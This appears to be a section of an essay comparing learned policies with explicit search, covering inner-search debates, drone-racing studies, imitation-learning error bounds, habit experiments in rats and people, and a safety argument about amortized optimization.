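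Ivan Vendrov argues that the preference for short programs has little force in practice. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, he says people write short programs because their own time is scarcer than computing time. The shortest program for sorting a list is probably one that shuffles it at random until it is in order, which would be too slow to use. When training a neural network, by contrast, the designers fix the number of layers, the operations per layer and the working memory beforehand, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to improve results within those limits. Any computation used to compare candidates is then unavailable for producing a better direct response. Vendrov expects the result to look more like a loose bundle of heuristics than like search.

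He limits the argument in several ways. He defines search as evaluating several candidates and returning the best, so a network could still learn to steer toward a goal as a thermostat does. He also expects search to appear where there are no shortcuts to learn, as in randomly generated mazes. Future training methods might also put more pressure on length, as evolution did because the instructions for a brain had to fit into a genome.

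One commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently. John Wentworth objected that search in his sense, a general way of turning problems into plans, need not evaluate many candidates. People working on a hard problem, for example, spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies. If a network can learn a method like that, the computation needed to compare thousands of candidates is no argument against it. Vendrov replied that he would not call such reasoning very search-like, so part of this dispute is again about what "search" means.

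Another objection was that simple behaviors correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so training is more likely to produce them. Vendrov answered that gradient descent favors functions with a small norm, a measure of size, and that these functions don't necessarily have short descriptions.

The evidence so far does not decide between the two sides. The arithmetic heuristics in language models are what Vendrov would predict. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a simple network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. Chess networks now play very well, and one of them shows signs of look-ahead, but those signs are not enough to show that it runs a tree search. Hubinger and colleagues also expected search to be more likely when a system can store intermediate results and return to them, and this fits language models that reason in writing.

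### Drone racing: a trained policy against optimization in flight

In drone racing, trained policies without search have beaten controllers that optimize in flight. Such a policy could at best equal a search with an exact model, the right objective and unlimited time, but the controllers on racing drones have none of these.

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained network with two forms of model predictive control (MPC) in drone racing. An MPC controller uses a model of the drone to plan a short stretch ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. One version followed a fastest possible trajectory that had taken hours to compute beforehand. The other, contouring control, followed a rougher path and chose its speed along it during flight. The network learned by trial and error in simulation. Its reward at each step was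 the distance the drone gained toward the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating fast.

| Test | MPC on a planned trajectory | Contouring control | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The table gives average lap times and the share of successful flights. All three controllers relied on the simple model, either for planning or for training. Where that model was nearly right, optimizing in flight gave the fastest laps but many crashes. In the other two tests, the physics was new to all three controllers, and the network's performance fell the least. So search does not always adapt better to new conditions. An MPC controller computes new commands for each situation, but in these tests it did so with the wrong model.

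To find the cause, Song and colleagues first trained a network on the same objective as the trajectory-following controller. It tracked the trajectory less accurately than MPC did, so better optimization did not explain the trained policy's advantage. They then used the same method to train a network to make progress toward the gates. In the realistic simulator, the trajectory-following network failed, while the gate-progress network passed every gate. Song and colleagues conclude that the trained policy performs better because it "optimizes a better objective". An optimizer that has to finish within milliseconds needs a simple objective, such as staying close to a planned path, but a drone that does this may hit a gate if the path turns out to be impossible to follow. Training happens in advance, so it can use an objective that would be too hard to optimize in flight.

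*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about the size of the gap that Song and colleagues reported. It found that earlier studies had often tuned the learned controller for the task but only roughly tuned the controller it was compared with. When both had equal tuning and equal information, most of the learned controller's lead disappeared. The comparison controller in that study was an explicit formula, so neither controller searched in flight and the result isn't evidence for or against search.

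Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Strategizing at Speed*, isolated the effect of planning time. Their most thorough planner treats a race between two drones as a game and looks for a plan that is a best reply to the opponent's best reply. A simpler model predictive controller assumes that the opponent will keep the same velocity. When the simulator paused while the drones computed, the game planner won every race. When the clock kept running, it lost its advantage at the higher of two speeds. It needed about 60 milliseconds per plan on average, but sometimes took more than two seconds, by which time the drone had drifted off the track.

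Papuc and colleagues then trained a network to produce such plans directly, which takes 3.5 milliseconds. It beat all the planners when planning time counted. It also beat the game planner when planning time didn't count, so its advantage over that planner was not only speed. The game planner finds plans that are only locally best, and training over many situations may have produced better ones. In flight, a final optimization step still finds the nearest plan that the drone can physically carry out, but this step does not take into account who is winning the race.

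Very small networks are enough for a race without opponents. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes one with three layers of 64 neurons that sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. In April 2025 it beat three human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. In its fastest lap, the forces on the drone sometimes differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%, and the network still kept it stable. It came only third in a race with several drones at once, because it had no means of avoiding the others.

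### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

A policy's own mistakes can take it outside its training distribution, even if the world hasn't changed. Suppose a network learns to drive by imitating a good driver. The driver rarely leaves the lane, so the data contain few examples of steering back into it. Once the network drifts out of the lane, it is in a situation its training barely covered, and it is likely to make further mistakes.

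Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let the policy differ from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. The chance of at least one mistake during a run is then at most $\varepsilon T$. After a mistake, the policy may at worst pay the full cost in every step, which is at most $T$. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

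$$\varepsilon T\times T=\varepsilon T^2.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the limit on expected extra cost is 10, even though the policy agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time. A policy reaches this limit if it makes a mistake on the first step with probability 0.1, makes none later while on the expert's path, and can never recover from a mistake. Its average error rate over the 100 steps is 0.001, and its expected extra cost is $0.1\times100=10$. If the risk is instead 0.001 at each step, the expected extra cost is about 4.9, because the first mistake tends to come later. If the policy could recover immediately from every mistake, the expected extra cost would be 0.1.

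One remedy is to train the policy on the situations it reaches through its own actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The expert first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the demonstrations. Then the policy acts, and the expert records what it would have done in each situation the policy reached. A new policy learns from all the demonstrations and records collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The expert can be a search program, as in one test where a policy learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a near-optimal planner.

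If the policy's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its expected extra cost is at most

$$u\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right afterward. This is the same kind of quantity as the cost of a wrong entry in the ACAS X table. In the example, with $u=1$, the limit falls from 10 to 0.1. If recovery costs 5, it is 0.5. But if one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $u$ is 100 and the limit is 10 again. Training on the policy's own situations thus brings the cost down to about $\varepsilon T$ only where mistakes are recoverable.

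Later research showed that the quadratic growth can be avoided even without such training. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study policies trained only on demonstrations, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. They bound the chance of any mistake in a whole run instead of the error rate per step. If one policy covers all steps, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network can represent the expert exactly, the number of demonstrations needed grows with $T$ and not with $T^2$. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the learned policy worse relative to the expert. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for a given error rate, but good training can make that rate much lower in long tasks.

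For robots, errors can grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous, like a drone's thrust, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. If a deviation doubles at each step, one millimeter becomes about a meter after ten steps. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid this in general, though more varied demonstrations can help in milder cases.

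Researchers now apply the same reasoning to language models that carry out long tasks. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) cites the $\varepsilon T^2$ argument for agents that learn to use websites from a teacher's records, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) returns to the remedy from 2010. But drift does not explain every failure. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) examines a training method in which a student model acts and a stronger teacher scores each token it writes. The researchers let the teacher take over late in the task, in the situations where the two disagreed most. The teacher could still finish the task, and it did better than the student from the same point in every environment. This suggests that those mistakes were recoverable in the terms of the bound, and it counts against the common view that the student wanders into situations where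 the teacher's judgment is worthless.

A complete table does not drift in this way, because it has a correct entry for every situation it can reach. A planner with an accurate model does not drift either, because it plans again from wherever it is. Drift requires both mistakes and gaps in what the policy has learned.

### When the goal changes

Psychologists were testing for cached responses long before anyone built these networks. They change how much an animal wants something and check whether its behavior changes too. In an experiment Adams published in 1982, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some earned 100 pellets and others 500. Away from the lever, Adams then gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill, until they no longer wanted the pellets. Finally, Adams let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no pellets for doing so.

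This last detail kept the rats from learning afresh that pressing now led to something nasty. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less if the pellets had made them ill. Among rats that had earned 500, those made ill pressed about as much as those that still liked the pellets. The rats seemed to act on what pressing would bring them after moderate training, but after long training the response seemed to have become a habit.

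Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan gave an influential account of this in 2005. They proposed that the brain has one system that searches through the consequences of actions and another that stores a value for each action. The stored value $Q$ of pressing changes only through pressing. After each press with reward $r$, in the simplest version,

$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose pellets are worth 1 and long training has brought $Q$ to 1. Illness then lowers the worth of a pellet to 0. A system that searches predicts that pressing leads to a pellet, looks up what a pellet is now worth and gets 0. The stored value is still 1. In the final test it falls with each unrewarded press, to about 0.48 after seven presses if $\alpha=0.1$, but it falls just as fast in rats that never became ill.

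According to Daw and colleagues, the brain relies on either search or stored values, whichever is less uncertain. Search dominates at first because it makes better use of limited experience. Stored values become reliable with practice, while search always involves some computational error, so habits eventually take over. This also fits the finding that rats with two actions for two different rewards often stay sensitive to changes in a reward's value even after long training, since each action gets less practice and the stored values stay uncertain for longer.

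It has been hard to show that long training produces habits in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed buttons for snacks on three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people who had done so on only one day did not. De Wit and colleagues (2018) then described five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training. Two used tasks in which people avoided something unpleasant, one used rewards, and two tried to repeat the 2009 result. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues reported a preregistered joint study by four laboratories, which also found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that training did produce habits in people with little stress, but this needs confirmation.

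Testing people under time pressure gives clearer results. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practice which key to press for each of several symbols, then changed some of the pairings. People gave the new responses when they had enough time, but those who had practiced for days often pressed the old key when they had to answer within a fraction of a second. They still had the old response, but a slower process normally corrected it. The failures of 2018 may therefore mean that people have habits but usually have time to override them.

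Passing the test does not prove that a system searches. Suppose it stores, for each action $a$ in situation $s$, how often each later situation $s'$ is likely to follow, as a number $M(s,a,s')$. With $R(s')$ for the current worth of each situation, it can compute

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s,a,s')\,R(s').$$

If pellets lose their worth, $R$ changes and so does every $Q$ that depends on it, without any search. Researchers call the stored forecast $M$ a successor representation. It fails when the consequences of actions change, because $M$ is then out of date. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed consequences, which suggests that people partly rely on such forecasts. The first-move matrix for road maps likewise still works for a new destination, but not after a bridge closes.

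### New situations and a claim about safety

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the difference between direct and amortized optimization matters for safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before, while an amortized one can only generalize from its data. Millidge therefore expects an amortized optimizer's behavior in new situations to stay close to its past behavior and to be predictable before anyone uses it, which makes sudden jumps in ability less likely. For such a system, choosing the data matters as much as choosing the objective.

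The claim about direct optimizers is true as a possibility, but what a particular optimizer does depends heavily on its options and its model. A route planner never leaves the roads on its map, however long it computes. Song and colleagues' trajectory-following controller optimizes many times a second but can only stay near one path. Search becomes dangerous when it covers a wide range of actions and has a model good enough for it to find unexpected uses for them.

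The claim about amortized systems holds exactly for a complete table, because we can list every action it will ever take. But limiting a system's actions does not limit their consequences. For example, Barnett's lander reaches the crater using only familiar actions.

Networks are harder to judge, but the racing drones provide a test. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested networks trained on a single track on tracks they had never flown. None completed a lap. After the first gate, one turned right because its training track had required it, and crashed. Another crashed after the researchers added a gate to its own track at a point it already flew through, which required no change to its path. These networks stayed close to their past behavior, as Millidge predicts, but this predictability did not make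 them safe here because it caused the crashes.

Training on varied tracks can help a network generalize to new ones. A single network trained on a constantly changing set of generated tracks completed 69.8% of unseen ones. On four tracks designed by people, it was about 15% slower than networks trained for each track. On one of these four, it took 5.42 seconds in simulation, compared with 5.38 and 5.67 for two controllers that optimize in flight and need tuning for each track. The new tracks resembled the training tracks in general type, and Green and colleagues have not tested moving gates or new kinds of obstacle. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) shows that generalization can be limited to what varied in training. Its network handles randomly placed obstacles, which were part of its training, but fails on new track layouts.

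Other drones are also a new situation for a network that trained alone. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced copies of such networks against each other in simulation. Each flies the track well by itself, but in races of four they all chose the same line and had an 85% probability of colliding at the first gate. Networks trained against a varied set of opponents completed about 90% of the race distance with four drones, the number they had trained with, and 56% with eight. Four networks that had trained only with each other avoided collisions almost perfectly, but completion fell to about 60% when copies of one of them raced together, because they had learned to fly with particular partners.

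These results support a weaker version of Millidge's claim. What a trained policy can do well depends heavily on its data, and narrow data limit it severely. But the data predict its failures much less precisely than its successes. A commenter similarly objected that knowing how errors shrink on familiar inputs as a network grows is not enough to know how they shrink on unfamiliar ones, because nobody can list all the ways an input might be unfamiliar. The claim is also in tension with itself, because the more a policy can do in situations unlike its training, as chess networks do in positions nobody has played before, the less its training data limit what it might do.

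Millidge expects advanced systems to combine both kinds of optimization, and acknowledges that a network might learn to optimize directly within itself. Combining them can help in new situations. For example, *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2023) builds an MPC controller into a trained drone policy and reports better behavior outside the training distribution and when the drone's physics changes.

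Adding search can also weaken whatever limit the data provided. Suppose a language model gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. If a program has it write 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

If a flaw in the scoring ranks such answers first, the combined system gives one of them 63% of the time, even though the model has not changed.
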